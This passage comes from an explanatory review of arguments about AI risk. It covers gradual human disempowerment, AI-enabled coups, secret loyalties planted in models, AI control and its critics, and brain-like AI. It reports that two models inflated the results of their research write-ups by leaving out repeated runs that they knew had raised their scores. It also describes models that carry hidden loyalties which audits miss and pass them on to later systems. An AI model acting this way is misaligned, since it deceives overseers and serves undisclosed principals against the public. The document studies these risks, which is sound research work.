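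Davidson set out his doubts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He argues that if human labour becomes worthless and AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition doesn't change this, because owners can let AI run their businesses without oversight and still collect the profit. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily and give the money to people. As long as humans have most of the money, they also decide which culture sells. Davidson thinks there would be extreme inequality among humans, but some humans would remain in control.

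Davidson also finds it hard to see how the process could take power from the few dozen people who control the leading governments and AI companies. If researchers have solved alignment, these leaders can get truthful advice from AI about where they are heading. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

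Duvenaud replies that ownership doesn't guarantee control. In the interview highlights, he says that English aristocrats had land and political connections, but the industrial revolution created huge new wealth that mostly went to others, and that kings once had absolute power but ended up as figureheads. A small group of people might own a machine economy hundreds of times larger than today's, without understanding it or contributing to it, and find that nobody respects their property rights. Duvenaud concedes that this is one of the fuzzier parts of his argument and that humans might keep collecting a small share forever.

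These analogies are weaker than they look. The wealth that the aristocrats missed out on went to other people. Several kings lost their power through civil war or revolution, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual decline. Duvenaud has also suggested imagining monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a growing city and have humans to represent them. In his example, even the monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell the forest, and rent then bankrupts them. This can happen only if their investments grow more slowly than the cost of living beside the city. Davidson's owners hold most of the economy, so we would need a reason to think they would fall behind too.

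Davidson himself suggests a possible reason. In his scenario, about twenty companies build advanced AI and hundreds more adapt it. The systems don't seek power, but they are slightly misaligned, so they flatter their users and play down distant risks. People who sometimes let these systems pursue worthless aims get ahead of more cautious rivals, and adopt beliefs that justify letting them. Cautious people stay invested but become a shrinking minority, and humanity's share of resources falls.

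Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected, though he says only that it may be plausible. It is also the most distinctive version, because the AI in it is neither hostile nor fully trustworthy. He doubts that this middle state would last, because companies would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Those systems would either make steady progress or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, and the second case is the familiar takeover problem.

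### Would loyal AI advisers protect people?

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the problem would be mostly solved if people had AI representatives that were truly on their side and helped them use the power they already have. If people then learned that some way of organising society would leave humans powerless, they could choose a different one.

Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that companies and states will have AI representatives too. In his example, individuals now hold 60% of the world's capacity to act strategically, and companies and states hold 20% each. If everyone gets AI but richer parties can buy more computing power, individuals' share shrinks. A person who sues a large company today can sometimes outsmart it because the company also relies on human thinking, but a person's cheap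 AI model would probably lose to the company's best one. The company's AI systems could also share information and work toward a single aim, while millions of personal advisers would work toward different ones. Duvenaud adds that a government may not let its citizens have advisers that could organise an effective protest against it.

The original paper recommends AI representatives. Kulveit expects them to help a little, but he thinks people will also need something like a state designed to empower its citizens.

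Good advice may not be enough even when both sides have it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud gives the example of short online videos. Their makers know the videos waste time, and many viewers regret watching them, but any maker who switches to something more worthwhile loses views. Loyal advisers wouldn't change what the market rewards, but they might help people make and enforce agreements that are now too difficult. Duvenaud has said that the empirical crux for him is whether collective-action problems, in which everyone acts sensibly but all end up worse off, get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Good evidence that they get easier should therefore move him a long way toward Greenblatt's view.

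Researchers could study part of this now by having AI models of unequal ability negotiate with one another. Kulveit's research group began such experiments, then cut them almost to nothing for lack of funding.

### Can the problem wait?

Davidson suggests leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until later. People have to prepare in advance for a coup or an AI takeover because either might be over before anyone could respond. Gradual disempowerment would be visible as it developed, and by then people would understand it better and have more capable AI to help. Kulveit says some alignment researchers put it to him more bluntly, telling him that either aligned AI will solve the problem or we are doomed anyway.

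He replies that companies and governments will build that future AI after years in which weaker systems have reduced their need for people. The AI may be loyal to those institutions and not to the public.

Waiting is safe if people still have enough power to change course when the problem becomes obvious. If people notice that taxes on wages supply only a tenth of their country's revenue, the country can probably recover as long as it still has free elections, human soldiers and courts that the government obeys. If AI has already replaced the soldiers and officials, voters might see the problem but have no way to act on it. It therefore seems reasonable to postpone most of the work but find out early which losses would be hard to reverse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that Kulveit and colleagues include this among their research priorities.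 The paper also calls for a clearer definition of gradual disempowerment, even within the narrower field of military AI.

### Checks, resistance and whether the outcome would be bad

The economist Tyler Cowen considers the paper one of the smarter arguments he has seen but is far from convinced. In his Marginal Revolution post *Gradual Empowerment?*, he asks when humans were ever in control. He expects many cheap AI systems with many human owners to check one another, and thinks Chinese and American systems are unlikely to collude. He also notes that an individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies hardly ever unite to exploit one person.

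Part of this criticism doesn't apply. Kulveit and colleagues worry about competition, not collusion, and a world of many rival AI systems could have more competition. Duvenaud agrees with Cowen that people have little direct control over governments, which is why he thinks being needed matters so much. The point about individuals is harder to answer, since law and custom do protect people who have nothing to bargain with. But these protections developed in societies that needed most of the people protected, so it's hard to know whether they would last without that need.

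Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the scenario includes too little politics. In Kulveit's account, each change makes the next one worse, and society slides toward catastrophe without much opposition. But real societies also resist. People form movements, and countries adopt technologies at different speeds. Some may react before the harm arrives, just as depositors who expect a healthy bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore expects a future with more conflict and more possible outcomes. That is a good reason to distrust any forecast of smooth change, but it doesn't tell us who would win the conflicts. People resist most effectively when they can withhold something that others need, and AI may be taking away that ability.

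Others question whether the outcome would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, Matthew Barnett suggested that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. He observed that the aristocracy also lost influence through economic growth, and that people don't generally regard that as bad. Davidson argues more mildly that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a serious mistake, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

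Duvenaud answers that humans should at least decide what replaces them, instead of leaving it to competition. He estimates a 70–80% chance that almost everything he values will be destroyed by 2100, whether through gradual disempowerment or other causes. His estimate of the chance of a bad outcome would fall to 5–10% if he thought that a future of flourishing competition was valuable in itself, even without humans.

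### Which premises carry the argument

Five premises do most of the work. Researchers can test some of them much more easily than others.

| Premise | Main reason for doubt | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all work, including governing and fighting, better or more cheaply than people | People may insist on humans in some roles | Track wages, employment and who makes decisions |
| Institutions serve people largely because they need them | Votes, laws and habits may be enough | Compare places that came to need their residents' work less |
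| Competition punishes those who keep people in charge | The leading states and companies are few enough to cooperate | Run negotiations between AI systems; follow firms that keep humans in charge |
| Losses reinforce one another faster than people can repair them | People notice and resist | Follow incomes, policy and culture in the same places for years |
| People can't reverse the loss once they see it | They may still have votes, money and advisers | Hard to test beforehand, except by checking which powers people could take back |

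The full scenario requires all five to be true. To use an invented number, if each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones above it, the chance of all five would be 0.7^5, or about 17%. Someone who is fairly confident in every step should therefore still think the conclusion is probably false, though a 17% chance of an outcome this serious would be alarming.

The second premise is the most distinctive, and historical cases could test it in some ways. For example, some towns may come to draw most of their revenue from data centres that employ few people. If officials there became less responsive to residents than officials in similar towns, that would support the premise. If they didn't, voting would seem to protect residents more than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. A town would be an imperfect test, because its residents could still appeal to a national government that needs workers.

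### Polycrisis and accumulated harm

Catastrophe might also build up slowly while humans remain in charge. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, argues for this possibility by assuming a future fairly close to the present. He supposes that power stays divided among many people and human institutions, that change is slow enough for people to keep up with the help of AI tools, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. These assumptions rule out the usual takeover scenarios.

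He then argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance, accidents and lower wages. He claims that these harms will interact to do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the total will be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Suppose that disinformation alone would do 10 units of harm and an engineered disease 100 (the numbers are invented). If disinformation has also made people distrust health officials, the same disease might do 300, for a total of 310 instead of 110. An analyst who studied the two risks separately would miss 200 units. Some interactions could also reduce harm. For example, surveillance might help the police stop an attack with the disease.

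Bales aims only to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate. He concentrates on how things could go wrong and sets aside benefits such as better cyber defence, so readers can't judge from the paper how likely the catastrophe is.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related argument that existential risk can be "accumulative" as well as sudden and decisive. As Jedlička summarises it, her scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights violations. Each harm is survivable, but together they wear down the systems a society uses to recover, until a chain of events causes an irreversible collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control similarly and links it to a pathway in which people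 lose their jobs to AI and cannot afford basic needs.

Bales argues that the harms multiply one another, and Kasirzadeh describes how damage can stay hidden until a shock arrives. Kulveit and colleagues explain why institutions might stop trying to repair the damage. The warning signs would also differ. If Kasirzadeh is right, societies should recover more slowly from each successive shock, whereas if Kulveit and colleagues are right, human influence could fall while incomes rise and nothing seems to be going wrong. Better emergency planning would therefore help against a polycrisis or an accumulated collapse, but would do little for people whose government no longer needs them.

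### Models and measurements from 2026

Formal work has begun on parts of the problem. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who takes advice from an AI system, and defines an index:

disempowerment = value the person could have achieved alone − expected value after relying on the adviser

Both terms use the person's original goals. If someone could have achieved 10 alone and now expects 7, the index is 3. This can happen when the person becomes less able to manage without the adviser while their goals stay the same. The model leaves out changes in what the person wants, so it doesn't cover the cultural part of Kulveit's argument.

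*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture. One component is 1 minus AI's share of people's attention, averaged over different kinds of culture. If news and music count equally and AI produces 60% of the news and 20% of the music that people spend time on, the score is 0.6. This would be useful to track, but it doesn't quite measure influence. Listening to a song that an AI system wrote to the listener's exact wishes lowers the score, but reading a human-written article that an AI system chose for the reader doesn't. The index has a separate component for who chooses the content.

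Other papers extend the argument without testing it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will remove human judgement because they see it as an expensive bottleneck, and that people will still have votes after real power has moved elsewhere. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, suggests a link between individual and gradual disempowerment, since teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' values were distorted.

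Deger Turan, another of Kulveit's co-authors and the head of the forecasting platform Metaculus, was helping to develop a Gradual Disempowerment Index in August 2025. Duvenaud admits that it is hard to define, because it requires deciding what it means for a group to want something and then estimating what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. The fiscal models are more concrete, but they only show where a state's money might come from and don't show whether a state treats people worse when it needs their money less.

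### How neglected the hypothesis is now

Early in 2025, Kulveit guessed that fewer than ten economists took the problem seriously. In the 80,000 Hours interview that August, Duvenaud said that work on sudden loss of control was badly underfunded, and that work on this problem was even more so in relative terms. But he added that progress on it is much harder, and that better institutions and forecasting already have plenty of supporters.

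The idea is no longer obscure. Papers from 2026 apply it to taxation, culture, military AI and government, and critics from philosophy and economics have responded to it. But most of this work defines terms or argues about mechanisms. The International AI Safety Report and US federal documents cover the subject only briefly or piecemeal.

Whether this is too little depends on whose estimate we use. By Davidson's guess, the version in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI deserves about a tenth of the attention that misalignment gets, if the two are equally severe and tractable. It deserves less if, as Duvenaud says, it is less tractable. The case for more funding is much stronger for cheap tests of a disputed premise, such as the negotiation experiments Kulveit's group had to cut, than for another general statement of the theory.

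## Arguments that a small group could use AI to seize power

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it, but if governments and armies stop needing people, anyone who wants power has a chance to seize it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the top AI projects. Davidson considers this risk about as important as a takeover by AI itself, and "much more neglected".

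Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse to help even a dictator. AI that could do their jobs would remove that check. This argument is largely a forecast, because it concerns systems that are better than the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

### Why coups need cooperation

In Filan's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Davidson distinguishes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers take over suddenly. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on their power one by one, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Mature democracies have resisted military coups well but look less secure against executive coups. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

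His account of military coups comes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore have to make everyone expect the coup to succeed. They seize radio stations to announce that they have already won. They may also call the generals together, declare that everyone present has agreed, and count on nobody objecting.

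A minority can win a coup if its opponents don't expect each other to resist. Suppose 90% of an army dislikes a coup, but each of these soldiers will resist only if they expect at least half of the others to do so. If they all expect the others to do nothing, nobody resists, and the remaining 10% takes the country.

Plotters still need cooperation once they are in power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so widely unpopular that it eventually gave way to a more democratic one. The country couldn't function without the people who had turned against the government.

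### Three ways AI could remove the check

The first risk factor is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. Davidson told Filan that under current US law it might be legal to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions. Leaders who use human helpers have to give them a justification they can believe in, which obedient machines would not need. After a coup, AI could keep the economy running through a general strike.

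Davidson thinks a plotter could seize power if 10% of an automated military force supported them and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Military AI designed, as a precaution, to do nothing when the law is unclear would therefore help whoever acted first.

The second factor is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him or her. Those systems would do the same to their successors, and the army would eventually deploy some of them.

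The third is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Rising costs or a government-led merger could leave only one leading AI project, and AI that speeds up research could put it far ahead. Its leaders might then keep the best models for themselves on security grounds. They could use these models to plan a political campaign, design weapons without employees who might blow the whistle, or hack the army's existing robots.

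Davidson and colleagues combine the three in a story set in 2030. The US government puts its most advanced AI development under one director, who replaces the human researchers with AI loyal only to him. He has it build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system, and the military adopts these systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, the director sends combat robots to surround the White House. The plan works only if every step succeeds, so it might fail if the project kept its human researchers or if the army bought its AI from several independent suppliers.

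### South Korea, December 2024

A recent failed coup shows how much refusal can matter. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which can vote to end it. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how several officers responded. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled access to the airspace over Seoul, refused the troops' helicopters three times because nobody would clearly explain their purpose. His refusals delayed their landing by 40 minutes, to 23:40. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, under orders to remove lawmakers from the building, told his soldiers to wait on the far side of a bridge. A legal officer in the Army's 1st Corps reported that its orders were illegal, and the corps stayed where it was, although other units sent troops.

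The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, received an order to drag lawmakers out and did not pass it on, according to OPB's *South Korea's president faces an impeachment vote* (2024). At 01:02 the lawmakers called for an end to martial law.

If software that followed Yoon's orders had controlled the airspace, the helicopters would have arrived at about 23:00, two hours before the vote, and robots would have crossed the bridge. This part of the historical analogy is strong.

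But officers' refusals were only one reason the coup failed. Citizens and lawmakers also barricaded the entrances, as Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* recounts. The trial court found that the plan was not very sophisticated and that there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and direct force. A better-prepared plotter might have succeeded despite the same refusals. The vote did not guarantee that the coup would fail, either. *Testing Democratic Resilience* (Won, 2025) points out that a South Korean president ignored a similar resolution in 1952. In 2024, many soldiers and police obeyed only half-heartedly, which gave the barricades and the vote time to take effect.

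Human helpers also risk punishment. In February 2026 the court sentenced Yoon to life in prison and his defence minister to 30 years, and both Yoon and the prosecution appealed. The national police chief, who had sent police to the Assembly but had not cooperated with an order to arrest lawmakers, got 12 years. The prospect of prison gives officials a reason to hesitate that an AI system would not have.

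However, a machine can refuse orders too. Engineers could write software that requires the purpose of a flight, as Kim did, and software has no career to risk by refusing. Whether automation weakens or strengthens the check therefore depends on who writes the rules and whether a leader can change them during an attempt to seize power.

### Loyalties that nobody discloses

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, examines the second risk factor in detail. A model has a secret loyalty if somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this to the people who run, audit or use it. Kwon and colleagues call that actor the principal, which could be a foreign state, a company or one executive.

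Secret loyalties vary in how often they are active, from a single narrow trigger to every conversation, and in how much freedom the model has in serving its principal, from one fixed action to whatever it judges most useful. A shopping assistant that recommends a certain brand whenever someone asks about printers would have a loyalty that is narrow in both respects. A much broader loyalty would be that of a government adviser that constantly looked for ways to help its principal and chose its own methods.

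Kwon and colleagues call the threat neglected because the usual remedies don't work against it. Customers, journalists and regulators can object if a company publishes a rule telling its model to favour the company, but they can't object to a loyalty they don't know about. Finding a secret loyalty takes technical work, which Kwon and colleagues urge the research community to prioritise. They also argue that the problem is tractable because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary, whereas an AI system that goes wrong by accident could end up with almost any goal. Investigators can list the likely beneficiaries and check whether the model treats them differently from comparable people or organisations.

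Researchers have built small test models with a hidden loyalty, and outside checks often missed it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026), a summary by the same group, says it is still unknown whether current methods could produce a broad loyalty. A plotter would probably find this kind the most useful, so the experiments support only part of the threat model.

#### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

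The best-known example from a deployed system is ambiguous. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, a model that shows users its reasoning. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking it to say in one word which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject before it answered. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the same conflict and found that 54 of Grok's 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) describes a test question about colonising Mars.

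xAI gave its explanation in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted a few days later. When a user asked Grok what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it knew that xAI had made it, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to match the company's position. xAI changed the model's instructions to require independent analysis. It also said that the behaviour was not the policy it wanted and that it was working on a fix to the model itself, as The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports.

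If that explanation is right, the model came to favour its owner without anybody planning it, so this was not a secret loyalty. It was also not well hidden, since users could watch the searches happen. But because such a bias can arise by accident, an auditor who finds one toward an executive can't infer a plot from it, and a developer who planted a loyalty could claim it was an accident.

### Proposed safeguards

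Davidson and colleagues want AI developers and governments to act before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. Their proposals include auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, being open about what new systems can do, monitoring what the systems are doing, and making security strong enough to stop insiders from tampering with training. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that companies should give no one, including executives, unchecked access to the training process. It advises governments to buy AI from several vendors and to get the tools for testing it from someone other than the seller.

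Davidson and colleagues concede that a leader could dismantle many of these measures on the way to power. But they argue that some would be hard for one person to remove, such as government oversight and terms of service that the software enforces. They add that leaders may never consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity, and that even powerful people have reason to support limits on everyone, since nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power. This last argument is weaker for a leader who already expects to be in that position.

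### Treating human and AI plotters as one problem

The safeguards against such a power grab resemble those against AI that deceives its developers. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) goes further and proposes dropping the usual distinction between misuse, where people do harm with AI, and misalignment, where AI does harm on its own. He suggests the term *misaligned coalition* for any group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately.

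Ngo's reason is that AI systems are becoming agents. A person who misuses an agent gives it an instruction and lets it work alone, and from then on it may behave just like an agent that chose the harmful goal itself. Developers can use much the same tools to monitor users and models. Checking whether somebody has planted a hidden behaviour in a model is also technically similar to checking whether the model is deceiving its developers. Ngo argues that defenders usually don't need to know whether humans or AI are in charge of a coalition.

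*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties, compares states, insiders, misaligned AI and terrorists as possible attackers. Insiders and misaligned AI both have direct access to the training systems and data. Treating them as the same threat works better for detection than for deterrence, because an insider who gets caught faces prosecution, while an AI system faces retraining or shutdown. To prosecute anyone, a court would need to know who was in charge.

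### Does existing work already cover this?

*How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* sets out the natural objection that safety researchers have been working on AI with hidden goals for a decade. Work on secret loyalties does overlap with that research, as Davidson himself stresses.

But much of the work on misalignment assumes that the developer is trying to make the system safe. An executive who wanted a secretly loyal AI might choose the auditors and control the security team. Progress on alignment could even make the problem worse, because better methods for giving a model the intended goals would help a plotter train a loyal AI. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists the ability to train such an AI as one of three conditions for catastrophic harm. So existing research probably covers much of the detection problem but little of how to oversee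 the people in charge.

### Would rivals stop a coup?

Power in most democracies is divided. The president commands the army, for example, while the best AI may belong to a private company. Courts, regional governments and competing firms could all resist a takeover. If open-weight models stay only months behind the best closed ones, a plotter's opponents would have capable AI too. Davidson and colleagues accept part of this, since they think the danger is greatest when one project is far ahead of its competitors.

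They expect that a small lead could grow. If AI makes research ten times faster, a rival three months behind would be missing 30 months of progress at the old pace. Rivals also have to act in time, and Singh's account of coups explains why a stronger side may not act. The objection seems strong against a company trying to seize a country while several other companies have similar models, but it is weaker against a head of state who already commands an automated army.

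### Safeguards that concentrate power

A commenter on Davidson's summary of the report suggested that cynical leaders would guard against a coup by putting allies in charge of AI companies, and might also speed up the race with China to make sure that any winner was on their side. Another commenter worried that hackers could impersonate a trusted leader or secretly alter a model's training. One obvious defence is to give fewer people access to the most powerful systems, but this would give those people more control.

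In his talk, Ngo explains why no single policy suits every threat. People who fear terrorists want to restrict AI, while people who fear governments or large companies want to spread it more widely. In his example, openly released models might help terrorists make biological weapons, but they could also help the public defend itself against a state that would have such AI anyway. Similarly, government oversight of an AI company makes a coup by the company harder but could give a president more control over the technology. Having the overseers answer to a court or to several political parties would reduce this problem.

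### Could preventing coups make an AI takeover more likely?

Davidson argued that work on coups would be worthwhile even if rule by a small group were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people do it. One of the commenters disputed the logic. If a coup ended the race to build AI, it might prevent an AI takeover that would otherwise have happened. Suppose that a coup destroys 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover destroys all of it. If *q* is the chance that AI would have taken over without the coup, then:

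net loss from the coup = 0.1 − *q*

With a *q* of 20%, the result is −0.1, so the coup would be the lesser evil.

The reply in the same discussion was that *q* is probably low when a coup succeeds. A plotter has to trust AI to seize power and can't easily have humans supervise it, because most humans oppose the plan. If the AI hands over the country as instructed, it was probably well aligned, and an AI takeover was never very likely. If *q* is 5% in such cases, the coup is a net loss of 5%. Davidson has also argued that one person ruling the world might be worse than an AI takeover, in which case the 10% is far too low. He agrees that each safeguard needs checking for its effect on both risks. Audits should reduce both risks.

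### Who works on it now

Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, started much of the current activity. Formation Research was looking for an important and neglected problem when the coup report came out, according to *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*. It is a start-up that studies extreme concentrations of power and how they could become permanent. Its founder, Alfie Lamerton, mentors new researchers with Joe Kwon of Guidelight AI Standards, according to *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a page from MATS, a training programme for the field.

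The secret loyalties agenda has ten authors, according to GreaterWrong's *Joe Kwon*, including Davidson and Ryan Greenblatt, who usually works on misaligned AI. The subject has a conference paper, a list of experiments and some prominent supporters, but few people seem to specialise in it. That seems like little attention for the risk, even if only part of the Delphi panel's high rating for power centralisation reflected fear of a coup. Technical research on secret loyalties has grown the most, but rules about whose orders a military AI system must refuse would address the first risk factor more directly. Those rules are mainly a job for lawmakers and armed forces.

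## Arguments for failures that current safety plans leave out

Auditors checking for secret loyalties and researchers studying scheming both look for AI systems with hidden aims. Some researchers think that even if this search succeeded, other serious problems would remain. AI could unintentionally give its developers bad safety research, or dangerous AI could come from a design that today's methods don't fit. Society could remain badly prepared for ordinary disasters that AI makes worse, and the AI systems themselves might be harmed.

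### Safety research that looks right and is wrong

AI companies hope that AI will do much of the research needed to make later, stronger AI safe. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2025 that this plan will probably fail because the AI's research will be bad, even if the AI isn't plotting anything. He was criticising AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing serious damage even if they try to.

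In Wentworth's threat model, a company builds AI about as capable as a human researcher and asks it how to align a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The AI produces what he calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance. He compares it to fake pictures of baby peacocks with fanned-out tails, which can fool anyone who has never seen a real chick. Nobody has seen a superintelligence either, and the company can't safely build one to test the answer, so it believes it has solved the problem and goes ahead.

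Obvious precautions may not help. If a team asks an AI to criticise its own proposal, the AI may find arguments that satisfy those particular researchers long before it finds a correct solution. Even if the team shows that the AI isn't scheming, the proposal can still be wrong.

Wentworth thinks this accounts for much more of the danger than scheming by early systems does. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a leading advocate of AI control, replied that the criticism described the programme's main limitations reasonably well but gave no good reason to spend less than, say, 20% of safety research effort on it. He also said that AI control doesn't cover getting useful research out of AI that isn't scheming, although he would like people to work on that. Both therefore accept that there is a gap, but they disagree about how much of the risk lies in it.

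#### Two tests of AI as a researcher

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after a correction for its slower training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

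Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. The models' recorded reasoning shows that both recognised the effect on their scores, so this was not quite the innocent error Wentworth describes. Owen and Bye can't tell whether it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. In any of these cases, the write-ups would mislead a company that relied on them.

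Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a less structured task. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one of them on how to control the personas that language models adopt. For each question, the model had six days, $3,000 of credits for running it, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the model's two papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested on one of the tasks, failed in much the same ways.

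The model started with sensible ideas, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up too early. In one paper it tried six statistics, none of which worked, and concluded that no signal from inside the AI system under study would help. A safety team would make the same mistake if it treated six failed searches for a hidden goal as proof that no such goal existed.

But these papers did not look right to the reviewers, who found the prose impenetrable, and the model's own reviews never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results, and the model dropped its more marketable claims when its experiments went against them. Their study therefore supports Wentworth's claim that AI can do bad research without scheming, but gives little support to Wentworth's other claim, that the research will fool people.

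#### Can people catch the errors?

The best reply to Wentworth is that people can check the work. People did check it in both studies, and AI reviewers helped. The model's reviews of its own papers raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the reviews ranked the faults poorly, listing fatal ones among many minor ones, and the model responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach.

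But the checkers in these studies had unusual advantages. Owen and Bye knew how well a good solution performed, and the reviewers in the other study had spent months on the same questions. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how to align a superintelligence. Kirgis and colleagues also can't say whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything, because both papers were bad. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, reports that a paper can read as sound even though nobody ran its experiments as described.

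Checking has to be very accurate if most AI-written safety results are flawed. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the results are sound, and that a reviewer passes 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones. Of every 100 results, 27 sound ones and 14 flawed ones pass, so about a third of the accepted results are wrong. A second reviewer who makes independent mistakes would cut that share to about 10%. But if both reviewers miss the same kinds of error, which is likely if they are copies of one model, the second will catch almost none of the flawed results that the first let through.

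A computer can score the answers to some safety questions. Anthropic had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Both models were small, and success meant a higher score on test data. Kirgis and colleagues list this as a case where agents outperformed people in a limited comparison. But a high score can't show that a method will work when the strong model is a superintelligence.

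Research on making AI more capable is often easier to score than safety research. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who worked on the Kirgis study, write that they expect rapid progress on measurable goals such as efficiency. If safety research has fewer such goals, AI will speed it up less, and safety could fall behind even if nobody believes a bad paper. It is therefore valuable to find safety questions whose answers people can easily check, and to have experts grade AI's answers to the rest.

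### Dangerous AI from a different design

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) says he thinks superintelligence will come from an undiscovered learning algorithm similar to the brain's. He guesses that over 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance instead see a smooth path from today's language models to superintelligence, and he thinks they are wrong.

Byrnes's main evidence is that brains exist. The human genome is fairly small, so the brain algorithm it specifies can't be extremely complicated, yet people with the same basic brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Nobody understands how this algorithm works. Byrnes expects that once somebody does, a single gaming graphics card could train an AI system to human level. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years.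 He tentatively puts such AI 5 to 25 years away.

If he is right, several safeguards would fail to carry over.

| Safeguard | Why it may work for language models | Why Byrnes expects it to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating the biggest developers | Training the best models takes huge data centres | Tens of thousands of groups could afford the training |
| Learning from human text | Models pick up considerate behaviour along with skills | The AI would have no built-in tendency to copy people |
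| Testing before release | A model's abilities change little after training | The AI would keep learning and could gain an ability after the test |
| Using AI for alignment research | Weaker models can help prepare for stronger ones | AI good enough to help would find it easier to build superintelligence |

The loss of imitation is central to his argument. He explains in *Foom & Doom 2* that a language model first learns to predict human writing, which directly makes it behave as people do in text. His rough guess is that an untrained model might produce a correct answer to a difficult mathematical proof with a probability of 10^-50, a model trained on text with a probability of 0.1%, and a fully trained one with a probability of 30%. On a logarithmic scale, learning from text would account for about 95% of that improvement.

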